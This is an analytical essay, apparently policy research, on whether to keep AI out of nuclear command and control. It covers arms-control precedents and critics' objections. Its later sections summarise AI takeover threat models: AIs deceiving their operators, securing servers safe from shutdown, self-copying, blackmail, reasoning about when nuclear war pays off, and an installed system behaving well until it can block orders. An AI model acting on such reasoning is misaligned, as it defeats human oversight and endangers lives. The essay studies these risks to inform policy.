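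Suppose a government deciding whether to automate nuclear command values mutual restraint at 4, automating alone at 3, both sides automating at 2, and restraint alone at 1. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and automation is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. If the two highest values are swapped, so that automating alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, automation is better by one point at every value of *p*, however much the government trusts its rival. An unverified promise can therefore help only if leaders see little advantage in automating alone. Even then, it works only while they trust the rival, and a crisis would test that trust most severely.

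Artificial escalation also calls for a broader rule than the one Biden and Xi endorsed. In the Taiwan example, both governments could leave the launch decision to humans and still end up in a nuclear war. Chaudhry and Klein recognise that such a crisis could start with conventional forces, so they want a US law requiring meaningful human control over every potentially lethal military decision.

None of this requires misaligned AI, since faulty data or bad luck could cause the first false alarm even if both systems did what their designers intended. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' op-ed distinguishes rogue AI and malicious use from another way people can lose control, which is to cede it "willingly under the illusion that they still have it". Here, that would happen through gradual delegation. An AI with its own aims might take advantage of commanders who had learned to defer, but the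 argument is just as strong without such an AI.

### Acting before the systems exist

The laureates draw a lesson from the first nuclear arms race. They write that the world had a chance to avoid a permanent state of fear while scientists were still developing nuclear weapons, and that "we failed". They want governments and AI developers to act while there is still a choice. The *Global Call* similarly urges governments to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". Applied to nuclear command, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

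1. Before a state builds AI into its nuclear command, it can renounce the idea without dismantling anything.
2. Afterwards, officers depend on the system, contractors earn money from it, and rivals have adjusted their own forces to it.
3. AI is developing fast, so the period before states build such systems may be short.
4. Therefore, governments should adopt the rule now.

The second premise is plausible, but the historical record is mixed. The organisers of the *Global Call* list precedents for international agreement, but most came after countries had built or used what the agreements restricted. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The clearest case of early action on the list is a non-binding 2005 UN declaration on human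 cloning.

So rules can still be made late, though this is often expensive. Delay can also weaken a rule, as it did when the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised those five countries as nuclear-weapon states and let them keep their arsenals. On the other hand, governments often act only after a scare, and Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A state may also be reluctant to renounce a technology because nobody yet knows how valuable it will be. France, Britain and the United States showed this reluctance when they objected to resolution 80/23.

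A rule on the launch decision could still come early, since Shanahan saw no sign in 2025 of plans to put AI into formal decision procedures. A rule on decision support may already be late. Kimball quotes the head of U.S. Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data. This doesn't prove that AI is part of NC3, but an organisation that relies on such software in one part of its work has less reason to keep it out of another.

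The case for acting early applies to both error and misalignment, but it is stronger for misalignment because a capable system with its own aims might resist correction. The *Global Call* relies on this concern when it warns that some AI systems have behaved deceptively and that people are nevertheless giving them more autonomy. But that warning is about AI in general, and a ban on AI in nuclear command, however early, would not restrict the same systems anywhere else.

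### From an easy limit to harder ones

Another argument for exclusion does not depend on how much danger the rule itself removes. Its supporters see a promise about nuclear command as a stepping stone:

1. Rival governments agree most easily on limits that cost them little and prevent a disaster that they all fear.
2. An agreement gives them a precedent, working contacts and some trust.
3. These make it easier to agree on costlier limits, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission or that nobody can shut down.
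4. Therefore, governments should start with nuclear command, even if the first rule does little against an uncontrolled AI.

The organisers of the *Global Call* come close to this when they describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. They want to build on existing precedents, including the 2024 statement, but do not claim that nuclear command has to come first. In their workshops with diplomats and researchers, the same six kinds of risk kept coming up, including loss of control but not nuclear command. People who can already discuss loss of control directly may not need to approach it through nuclear weapons.

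Of the main arguments, this one is the most relevant to AI that pursues its own aims, though only indirectly. The nuclear promise restricts what governments install, and the hoped-for protection against such AI would come from the later agreements. If those agreements are never made, the argument fails, regardless of the nuclear promise's merits.

A government under pressure to accept inspections or limits on AI development could instead cite its promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, which is easier to make, as proof that it takes the danger seriously. The promise could also prepare governments for those harder steps. Since either effect is possible, the argument has to rest on what governments have actually done.

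### What governments accepted and refused, 2022–2026

More nuclear powers now say they keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made their joint promise in 2022, and China joined the United States in a narrower one in 2024. Kimball also cites two reports to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia wrote that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, but it was describing its own practice, and the passage Kimball quotes does not mention AI. The United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. This wording is close to that of 2022, so the Trump administration evidently has not abandoned the earlier promise.

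The subject matter may also have widened. The 2024 statement dealt with nuclear use, whereas Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, as Reuters reports it, covers major military actions of every kind. The dialogue and incident channel from September 2026 cover AI generally. The dialogue lets the two governments discuss loss of control but does not oblige either to prevent it.

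Membership grew partly because the commitment was narrowed, since China accepted only the narrower version. In 2023 the United States tried to spread the broader wording through a political declaration on military AI. Kimball reports that the original draft repeated the 2022 sentence on nuclear weapons, but that the published version omits it. Work on the declaration has stalled in Trump's second term.

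Governments also refused to take harder steps. Kimball writes that the major military powers have generally resisted binding rules on military AI, and that the main nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how to put human control into practice. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for resolution 80/23, even though it was not binding. Trump told CBS News in November 2026 that he did not mind guardrails but would not accept falling far behind, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). No international commitment since 2022 contains the verification and enforcement that the *Global Call* asks for.

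The order of the agreements doesn't show that one led to the next. Resolution 80/23 provides the clearest link because it borrows the wording of the 2022 promise. That is how a precedent should work, yet all three governments that had made the promise voted against the resolution. The 2024 and 2026 statements have no such textual link, and the Reuters report on Bessent's remarks does not mention the earlier pledge. His silence is weak evidence against a link, since a member of Trump's cabinet has little reason to credit Biden, but supporters of the stepping-stone argument need positive evidence, such as a negotiator saying that the first agreement made the second possible.

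The 2026 talks also have a simpler explanation. Khaleej Times describes them as following incidents in which AI agents escaped their operators' control, including OpenAI agents that hacked into websites. Washington and Beijing might have opened a channel for AI incidents after such events even if Biden and Xi had never discussed nuclear weapons. The earlier pledge may have helped by showing that the two governments could agree on something, but the public record is not enough to separate its influence from that of the incidents.

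### What the institute conceded in 2023

Chaudhry and Klein wrote that policies confined to the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons, such as limits on AI in nuclear command, cannot remove the nuclear risks from AI. They gave disinformation and cyberwarfare as examples of the remaining risks. Attackers could use AI to find unknown flaws in nuclear security, or to deceive and blackmail people in the chain of command. Better surveillance could also convince a government that a rival had located its hidden missiles, which would give that government a reason to use them early.

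All of this could happen to a state that had no AI anywhere in its nuclear command. Tegmark similarly told TIME that year that military guardrails on life-and-death decisions would do nothing about cyber vulnerabilities. Chaudhry and Klein therefore wanted the United States to audit and license advanced AI systems in civilian use, and to test whether they could spread dangerous misinformation or help someone attack military networks. They were thinking mainly of human attackers, but critics of the exclusion norm apply the same reasoning to an AI that acts for itself.

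## The objection that an AI takeover would not need a place in nuclear command

An AI that set out to take power would choose its own methods, and it might have no use for a place in nuclear command. A government could keep AI out of its warning networks and launch procedures, exactly as it had promised, and still lose control of AI in some other way. The objection has four steps:

1. A safeguard reduces a danger only if it blocks a path that the danger would otherwise take.
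2. An exclusion norm blocks one path, the formal integration of AI into nuclear command.
3. Published accounts of an AI takeover seldom follow that path.
4. Therefore, the norm does little to prevent a takeover.

Some nuclear specialists hold a milder view. According to NTI (2025), the Nuclear Threat Initiative's scientific advisers worry that keeping a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" while the technology around nuclear command changes so fast. But they were discussing nuclear security in general, rather than an AI takeover specifically.

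The first premise needs refining, because an AI with its own aims can change its plans. Suppose it has one attempt to gain power and could engineer a pathogen, with a 30% chance of success, recruit people, with a 20% chance, or misuse a post in nuclear command, with a 10% chance. It will choose the pathogen, so barring it from nuclear command leaves the danger at 30%. Even blocking the pathogen would lower the danger only to 20%, because the AI would turn to recruitment. Faulty software does not look for another route when one is blocked, so if it could start a war through any of three systems, removing it from one would remove that system's share of the danger. The objection therefore challenges the norm as a defence against misaligned AI, but hardly affects the case for it as a defence against error.

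### What the AI does in published scenarios

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky assumes that AI systems are already coordinating against humanity and asks whether they could win. He argues that they would not have to be much cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. He imagines a first human-level AI that takes about 10<sup>30</sup> calculations to train and 10<sup>14</sup> per second to run. The computing power used to train it could run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or roughly 300 million years. The company that trained it could instead run several hundred million copies for a year, which is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces.

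These copies would still be vulnerable, since people could attack or switch off the few places that house most of the servers. Karnofsky therefore sees the decisive step as acquiring a "headquarters", property where AIs can run servers and factories without risk of shutdown. The AIs might recruit people through blackmail or honest promises and have them rent the buildings. They might also deceive the company that runs them into thinking its servers are doing profitable work. From their headquarters, they could build military equipment, develop weapons such as pathogens, or break into enough computers to disable everyone else's forces. In a second version, people cautiously run only a few AIs, but one of them breaks into enough servers to copy itself and earns the money to rent more.

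Neither version involves nuclear weapons. But Karnofsky expects people to give AIs direct control of weapons such as drones and military aircraft, simply because this would be useful. So his main scenario may involve AIs that are formally integrated into the armed forces, though not into nuclear command.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, discusses eleven factors that could help or hinder an AI seeking power, including money, computing hardware, secrecy and influence over people. He mentions nuclear weapons only under the last factor, the capacity for destruction, along with biological and chemical weapons. He does not explain how an AI would obtain them, and he notes that its main route to power could be peaceful, such as selling valuable goods and services. He also argues that people could lose their say in the world to many competing AI systems, not just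 to a single one, much as chimpanzees have little say even though no one person rules the world.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that the ordinary incentives to use AI could be enough to make people lose their influence over society, even without hostile AI or a sudden leap in the technology. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss as unintentional, with many actors and no defining event. In the version it maps, AI displaces people from paid work until they can no longer afford basic necessities, without anyone having to fire a weapon.

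### RAND's nuclear scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examines how an AI might exploit three dangers that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician set out to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

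The report considers three ways for AI to bring about the use of nuclear weapons, according to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*:

- **Deliberate integration.** A government introduces AI models into the chain of nuclear decisions. RAND describes this as a possibility for the near future.
- **Deception.** "Soft" disinformation, such as messages about an adversary, convinces leaders that a strike is necessary. "Hard" disinformation deceives them with manipulated technical data or signals.
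- **Unauthorised control.** An AI enters the decision chain at some future point when nuclear safeguards are weak, most likely through computer networks rather than by physical means.

The Sociable treats the three as steps that an AI would have to complete together, but the quoted passages read more naturally as describing alternatives. If so, an exclusion norm that stopped the first would still leave the other two, whereas it would stop the whole scenario if all three were necessary.

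RAND also identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction by any of the methods studied. The AI would need extinction as an objective, control of the key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons, and the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough. It would also have to keep working without human maintainers, because some people would survive the first blow. Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these was missing. Reliably denying an AI control of the physical systems would therefore be enough to prevent extinction by these methods, but an exclusion norm only stops governments from giving it that control.

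Even with all four, RAND found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer considers the worst case, in which an AI launches all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. People are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all. Fires in the most fuel-dense areas would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. He expects some people would survive and might be able to rebuild the population.

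The team was less reassured about the other dangers. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. A few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report adds that an AI that could strike the remaining population centres with nuclear weapons after a pandemic might not need such a lethal pathogen. An AI trying to cause extinction would still have better tools than a nuclear arsenal, which supports the objection.

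But extinction is a much stricter test than takeover. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people and left AI systems in charge of the survivors would not be extinction, but it would be among the worst outcomes that supporters of exclusion fear. RAND's nuclear finding concerns what the weapons could do once an AI had them, so it is less relevant than the three routes to whether the norm would help.

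| Scenario | Decisive step | Do nuclear weapons appear? | How does the AI reach them? | Would an exclusion norm block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | AIs secure property where people cannot shut them down, then gather enough force to win | No | It does not need them | No |
| Carlsmith | AI systems gain power faster than people can correct them | Yes, in a list of destructive means | He does not specify | Only if a government had given the AI access |
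| Kulveit and colleagues | No single step; people gradually lose influence over society | Not as part of the mechanism | It does not need them | No, except for delegation inside nuclear command |
| RAND, deliberate integration | A government puts AI into the decision chain | Yes | The government provides access | Yes, if the government keeps to it |
| RAND, deception | Leaders act on false messages or data | Yes | Through the people who decide | No, unless the false data comes from an AI that the government installed |
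| RAND, unauthorised control | An AI gets into the decision chain through computer networks | Yes | By intrusion | Not directly |

The third premise mostly holds up in this comparison, since only one of the six scenarios depends on formal integration into nuclear command. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke make a similar distinction in a book chapter that outlines six ways in which AI used "in-, around-, or against-" nuclear weapons and their command systems could add to the danger. An exclusion norm mainly addresses AI used in those weapons and systems.

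Still, scenarios are weak evidence about what a real AI would do. Karnofsky wanted to show that AIs could win at all, and Carlsmith offers his examples only as illustrations because he thinks a real case would probably involve mechanisms that nobody is well placed to foresee. Writers trying to convince sceptics may also avoid plots that begin with a general handing over the launch codes, because the obvious reply would be to keep the codes from the AI. So although the absence of nuclear command from most of these scenarios shows that an AI might not need it, an AI might still use it if given the opportunity.

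### Why an AI might avoid nuclear war, or start one

A power-seeking AI would have practical reasons to avoid a nuclear war. It runs on chips in data centres that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and a large nuclear war would destroy much of the power grid and kill many of the people who maintain it. In its pathogen scenario, RAND likewise expects the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down once enough people have died. Replacing the hardware would also be slow. Carlsmith notes that a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars, and that making advanced technology can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments. An AI that was quietly gaining money and influence would put the hardware and infrastructure it depends on at risk by starting a nuclear war.

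The strength of these reasons depends on how well the AI could recover. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay about nuclear deterrence, argues in a comment that an AI could accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if its enemy lost everything, because it could restore itself from backups and rebuild from the remaining 1%. The essay's author partly agrees, replying that anyone who cares mainly about the distant future and can easily be rebuilt needs a smaller military advantage before a first strike becomes attractive. But backups cannot repair power stations, so the reader's argument assumes that the surviving 1% includes machines able to run and rebuild an industrial economy without people. RAND listed this ability as the AI's capacity to operate without human maintainers. Until such machines exist, an AI has a strong interest in the survival of human technicians.

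The AI's interest in peace could also disappear quickly. Let *q* be its chance of gaining lasting control without a nuclear war, and *s* its chance of surviving a nuclear war and gaining control afterwards. If control is all it cares about, it prefers war whenever *s* is greater than *q*. An undetected AI might have a *q* of 50% and an *s* of 1%, so it would avoid war. If people then discovered it and prepared to cut its power, *q* might fall to almost zero, and the AI would prefer war for the 1% chance of control.

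This is a problem for the objection, which assumes that an AI denied one route can take another. Engineering a pathogen or winning over a president's advisers takes time, and an AI facing shutdown within the hour may not have enough. An AI that a government had installed in nuclear command would already have access. Keeping AI out would therefore remove a last resort that might be hard to replace at short notice, even if an AI with more time would choose another route.

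An AI might also threaten a nuclear war that it did not want. Carlsmith thinks threats of destruction could be a key part of how an AI pursues other ends, and Karnofsky suggests that people would hesitate to attack an AI headquarters that had enough destructive power, much as they hesitate to attack some small countries. Such a threat would be more believable if the AI had little to lose. The AI could make the threat with nuclear weapons, but it might also be able to use a pathogen, so denying it the nuclear arsenal would not necessarily prevent blackmail.

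An AI could also provoke a war between states. Carlsmith lists spreading confusion, conflict and mistrust among the ways an AI could weaken human institutions. If it set two nuclear powers against each other, both would have less attention to spare for it. Andersen imagines an AI that steers a conventional battle towards a nuclear launch without having access to nuclear weapons. An AI might intend only a limited crisis but misjudge how the two sides would react, especially if artificial escalation had already shortened the time they had to decide.

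States could also start the war on their own initiative. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that leaves aside wars started by misaligned AI, explains this with an argument from the political scientist James Fearon. Suppose one country is about to build AI so powerful that its rival could never again resist it. Both countries would be better off with a peaceful bargain, but the leader cannot credibly promise not to exploit its power later, so the rival may decide to attack while it still can. Human leaders would make that decision themselves, so an exclusion norm would not affect it. The essay also argues that such a war probably would not stop AI. Most technological knowledge would probably survive, and the surviving powers, now more fearful and hostile, would have stronger reasons to rush for powerful AI.

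All these cases concern an AI that wants to cause or threaten a nuclear launch. An AI might instead want to prevent one, because nuclear weapons are among the few means people would have of destroying a well-defended headquarters. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers how a country far ahead in AI could overcome a rival's nuclear forces by destroying the weapons or the command system, intercepting the missiles, or wearing the rival down through pressure and persuasion. Its author thinks that cutting off the American chain of command would be very difficult because it has so many backup people and communication systems. An AI acting for itself from outside the command system would face the same obstacle.

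A place in nuclear command might be useful even to an AI that never intended to launch anything, and the objection does not account for this. An AI that the government had trusted with part of the command system could make that system fail at a moment of its choosing, and might only have to delay an order or hide a warning to do so.

### When people hand over the decisions themselves

The objection treats a place in nuclear command as one tool that an AI might use to gain power. The strongest reply is that if people gradually hand more decisions to AI, it does not need to seize anything, and giving it authority over nuclear weapons would itself be part of losing control.

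Carlsmith explains why people might do this even if they knew the risk. He imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees much smarter than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they solve problems in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees do not care about helping people and would take power if it brought them more food. But they can design vaccines in a pandemic and devise winning military strategies, so some people will use them, and their rivals will feel pressure to do the same to avoid falling behind. Nuclear command may offer a further temptation, since Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that an automated launch system could make threats more credible.

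The framework in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* shows what delegation might look like from the inside. Chin and colleagues argue that controlling something requires, among other things, a working "control loop" that senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. In nuclear command, satellites and warning teams do the sensing, the president decides, and the command centre and launch crews intervene.

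Suppose a government first lets an AI merge the sensor data, then lets it assess whether an attack is real, and a few years later has it draw up the president's options. The president still decides, so the government can truthfully report that a human is in the loop. But the president relies on the AI's assessment of the attack and chooses from the AI's list. Chin and colleagues list distorted or biased information as one way sensing can fail. They also argue that whoever is in control needs enough capacity to deal with obstacles, including enough time to react. A president with less than ten minutes to decide may have no way to check the AI's assessment.

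Not every use of AI in nuclear command is a loss of control. Chin and colleagues stress that control comes in levels, and that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A program that cleans up radar data might leave the president's control intact, or even improve it. The danger comes when people can no longer reverse the decision to use AI, for example because the old software is gone, the officers who could do the work by hand have moved on, and the war plans assume that the AI will respond within seconds. A military could test how dependent it had become by running an exercise with the AI switched off. If its commanders could not get through a simulated crisis, they would have lost control in the narrower sense too, since they could not shut down a system they depended on.

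The reply therefore supports only a broad norm. Shanahan warns that the consensus that humans should make launch decisions draws attention away from the integration of AI across the rest of nuclear command, which could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. Every step in the example above would comply with the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi. Resolution 80/23 comes closer to addressing the problem because it demands human control and oversight of whole systems, but it would allow each step as long as oversight continued.

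Defenders of the objection might answer that gradual change leaves time to reverse course. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, since frightening failures of AI might lead to new laws or bans, just as accidents led the United States and other countries to use less nuclear power. He also thinks someone in 1950 would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further than they did. But he doubts that warnings would be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem is still growing. More capable AI systems might also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would notice, so warnings could become rarer while the danger grew.

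Another weakness of the gradual accounts is that they assume uninterrupted technological progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes in its critique of such scenarios. A nuclear war would interrupt that progress. It could also be the disaster that completes the process, since *Dimensional Characterization* describes smaller disruptions that weaken a society until a critical event brings on a catastrophe. A false alarm could be such an event if officers had forgotten how to judge a warning without AI.

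Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the economy, culture and the state, of which nuclear command is a small part. They call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes in society. A country could keep its nuclear command entirely human while AI ran most of its industry and drafted its laws. Its leaders could still threaten destruction, but they might have little influence over anything else.

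### Which scenarios the objection defeats

The objection shows that keeping AI out of nuclear command would not be enough to prevent a takeover. The rule would not stop an AI from hiding on rented servers, paying people to help it and developing its own weapons, or from deceiving a president from outside the command system. It also would not prevent an attack with an engineered pathogen or a loss of human influence that spreads through the economy, or keep a government from starting a war because it fears its rival's AI.

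The objection fails wherever the AI's access comes from a government, most clearly in RAND's first route. It also fails for an installed system that behaves well for years because it has no reason to act yet. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave this way, mostly cooperating while their role grows, until they see a chance to win. Such a system could use a place in nuclear command as a last resort or to block orders, even if it had other plans for taking power. The objection also does not answer the fear of gradual delegation inside nuclear command, since a broad norm restricts that delegation directly.

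The norm does not bind an AI that breaks into a network, but it could still hinder one by keeping people in the command system. Carlsmith expects automated systems, including weapons, to be much easier for an AI to take over than systems that need human labour. An intruder might only have to issue an order if the command system were fully automated, but if officers still had to turn the keys, it would have to fool them too.

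## The objection that leaders would never give the decision to a machine

Formal integration starts with a government's choice, and some critics doubt that any government would let AI decide on a nuclear launch. Singer (2026), whose books on war and technology feature heavily on US military reading lists, makes this argument in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay AI Frontiers published in June. He says that AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war, but that no government is likely to hand the decision to AI itself. He regards simulations that put a language model in charge of nuclear weapons, such as a widely reported one by King's College London, as studies of a situation that will not arise.

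### Why leaders would keep the decision

Singer accepts that the technology may improve and that governments may change or ignore their laws. But he argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision, and the most important one a leader could make. Politicians rarely doubt their own judgement, and he thinks it absurd to expect them to let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide on a nuclear strike. Voters would object too, he argues, citing a finding that only 3% of Americans would trust information from AI "almost all of the time". A democratic leader who proposed giving the decision to an AI could therefore expect to lose office.

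Dictators have even less reason to share the decision. In China, he writes, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. The Chinese armed forces want AI partly so that Beijing can control operations more closely, and that requires machines that follow the leader's orders.

The armed forces would also gain little. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets. They had to find hidden launchers, hit them, check the damage and sometimes try again, and AI can speed up each step. But nuclear targets are mostly large, and planners usually choose them in advance. A missile field may have been on the list for years, so software that finds targets faster would save no time there.

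Specialists disagree about whether leaders trust AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 people from government, research and philanthropy. Some participants expected national leaders, who tend to be older, to distrust AI. Others said leaders often accept it more readily than their subordinates do.

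Singer's argument is strongest for a leader who is alive, able to communicate with the forces and able to choose. Soviet leaders also guarded their power closely, but the dead hand was meant for use if they were already dead. A leader who fears being killed in a first strike has to choose between a machine, a subordinate with authority to launch, and no retaliation, and a dictator who distrusts his generals might prefer the machine.

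Even a small chance of delegation also adds up across governments. Suppose each of the nine nuclear-armed states has a 2% chance of automating its launch decision in a given decade. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup>, or about 17%. A risk of that size would be worth reducing, but the norm may not reduce it much, since five of the nine states have joined none of the declarations on human control.

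### What the Chinese procurement notices show

Singer's most concrete evidence is a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI, in which he says projects using AI for nuclear decisions "did not feature once". The study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined notices from 2023 and 2024 that invited companies to bid for contracts. It covers command, sensing, targeting, cyber operations and similar tasks, but does not discuss nuclear command or report the result Singer cites.

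The absence is weak evidence, because such a project would be unlikely to appear in these notices. They were all public and unclassified, and the armed forces used them largely to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. Many offered small budgets, often with deadlines of three to six months, and none sought a major weapons system. A government that wanted AI in its nuclear command would probably give the work to a trusted contractor in secret. If an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China has such a project, and a 5% chance that it would appear in the notices if it existed, finding nothing should lower the first estimate only to about 19%.

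The notices do show an interest in AI that advises on strategy. Probasco and colleagues found requests for systems that would collect news, social media and business data to forecast unrest and political tension, and at least one for a system to help commanders plan responses to major events. The Chinese military hopes such tools will make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. A forecast that the United States was preparing to attack could influence a nuclear decision even if nobody had built the system for that purpose. Probasco and colleagues warn that Washington may have to rethink how it sends signals to Beijing if software increasingly interprets them.

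Yuan (2026) describes debates among Chinese specialists about the benefits and risks of bringing AI into the nuclear enterprise. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* summarises a separate review of more than 50 Chinese academic articles, which found that many defence experts feared rapid and uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war. These sources make the lack of nuclear references in the procurement notices even less informative, though they don't show that China plans to automate a launch.

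### If the 2024 promise changed nothing

Singer thinks Biden and Xi found it easy to promise human control over nuclear use because neither would have considered anything else. If he is right about every nuclear-armed state, a norm limited to the launch decision prevents nothing. It might even do harm by drawing money and attention away from more likely causes of war, three of which he names.

Singer first considers arms racing. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads, 16% of the American total of 3,700. Singer doubts that leaders would tolerate such a gap in AI, because they fear whoever gets ahead could stay ahead permanently. He also expects AI to cause misperception, partly through fabricated images and partly because nobody can count a rival's AI capabilities the way they can count ships. During the Cold War, Americans wrongly believed in a "missile gap" even though missiles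 are much easier to count than AI capabilities.

The third danger is a shorter warning time. A boost-glide weapon launches on a rocket, then uses AI-enabled controls to manoeuvre around sensors and defences. Singer estimates that this could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The Irregular Warfare Center also warns that Russian hypersonic and anti-satellite weapons leave less time to verify an alert. But infrared satellites should still detect the rocket launch, so the main difficulty would be tracking the weapon and working out its target. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast already leave very little time.

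These are serious dangers, but Singer offers little evidence that the norm distracts from them. His long list of funders shows that research on AI and nuclear war attracts money, but not that the same people would otherwise have worked on hypersonic weapons. And if the 2024 promise was as easy as he says, it cannot have taken much diplomatic effort. Some advocates of exclusion work on both problems. Kimball (2026), for example, opens *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* with the American, Chinese and Russian plans to upgrade their arsenals.

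A promise could also help governments that never intended to delegate. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop discussed the risk that states would assume a rival had connected automated launch to its warning system. Shanahan similarly argues that the mere perception that a state is reducing human oversight could be destabilising. A shared rule might calm such fears if rivals trusted each other to follow it. Shanahan also expects states to become more likely to put AI directly into nuclear command if no agreement or norm limits its use. His expectation contradicts Singer's view only if some future leader would be tempted to delegate, which neither man can show.

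### What American officers want from AI

American commanders agree with Singer about who should decide, but they still want AI in the systems that support the decision. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) reports on a conference panel of Air Force and Space Force officers. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara assured the audience that the president would always make the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Major General Ty Neuman, the planning director of Air Force Global Strike Command, said that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3 and that speed was probably the most critical reason.

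Neuman gave the example of transmitting orders. He imagined signals travelling along many paths, some of them compromised, and an AI choosing the fastest and most secure path from the decision-maker to the forces. He said a human operator could not work this out, but he also wanted a human in the loop to check that the transmitted data was right. That person could perhaps confirm the content of a message, but would have to trust the AI about the route. If the AI chose badly, a lawful order might arrive late or not at all. That would violate the "always" requirement of nuclear command, even though no one had delegated the launch decision.

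In November 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, described another use for AI. He said that if a president asked him for a plan, he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He denied wanting anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*, and said he wanted help with intelligence and with tracking the state of his forces. His example weakens the claim that speed gains little. Even if planners chose the targets long ago, staff still have to assess the situation and prepare options that fit it, and they have very little time if missiles are on the way.

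It is uncertain how quickly any of this will happen. Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. This supports Singer, though they add that work continues in some areas, such as the cybersecurity of NC3. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a 2022 Pentagon strategy for joining up command across the armed forces, with AI interpreting the incoming data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. That would not by itself put AI inside nuclear command, but it would let AI's conclusions reach it more directly.

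### Few rules for the systems around the decision

Participants at the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into NC3. The Federation of American Scientists put this more firmly in its summary, writing that no government guidance existed. The Future of Life Institute funded the workshop, but participants included people from the executive branch and Congress.

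They said parts of the command system already used AI, mainly for early warning and signal processing. Much of this was "classic" AI, which follows programmed rules rather than learning from data. They saw little risk in using AI for maintenance and much more in using it for planning, targeting and decision support, where people have less chance to check the output. They also questioned the usual reason for using AI, to give the president more time. Simpler technology or changes in doctrine might provide that time with less risk, and faster analysis might only encourage everyone to decide sooner.

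The gap apparently remained in March 2026, when the Federation of American Scientists still listed explicit guardrails and a special testing regime among the steps for the government to take. In its account of a second meeting, it said testing and norm-building lagged behind the development of new uses. There may be secret guidance or rules issued since then, and section 1638 already puts the general principle into American law. But that principle does not specify how many false alarms a warning model may raise, or when a program that summarises intelligence needs a new review before it starts suggesting options. The federation called this kind of change in a tool's use "function creep" and wanted agencies to require new testing and authorisation before a tool moved into a more sensitive role.

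### How a supporting system could shape the order

Everyone in this dispute expects a human to give the order. Singer, the American officers and Shanahan disagree about how much AI in supporting roles could influence that decision. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, notes that AI can be integrated into NC3 in many ways while keeping people involved in the decision. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, agrees with Singer's main conclusion but predicts that AI's most important effect will be on how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining.

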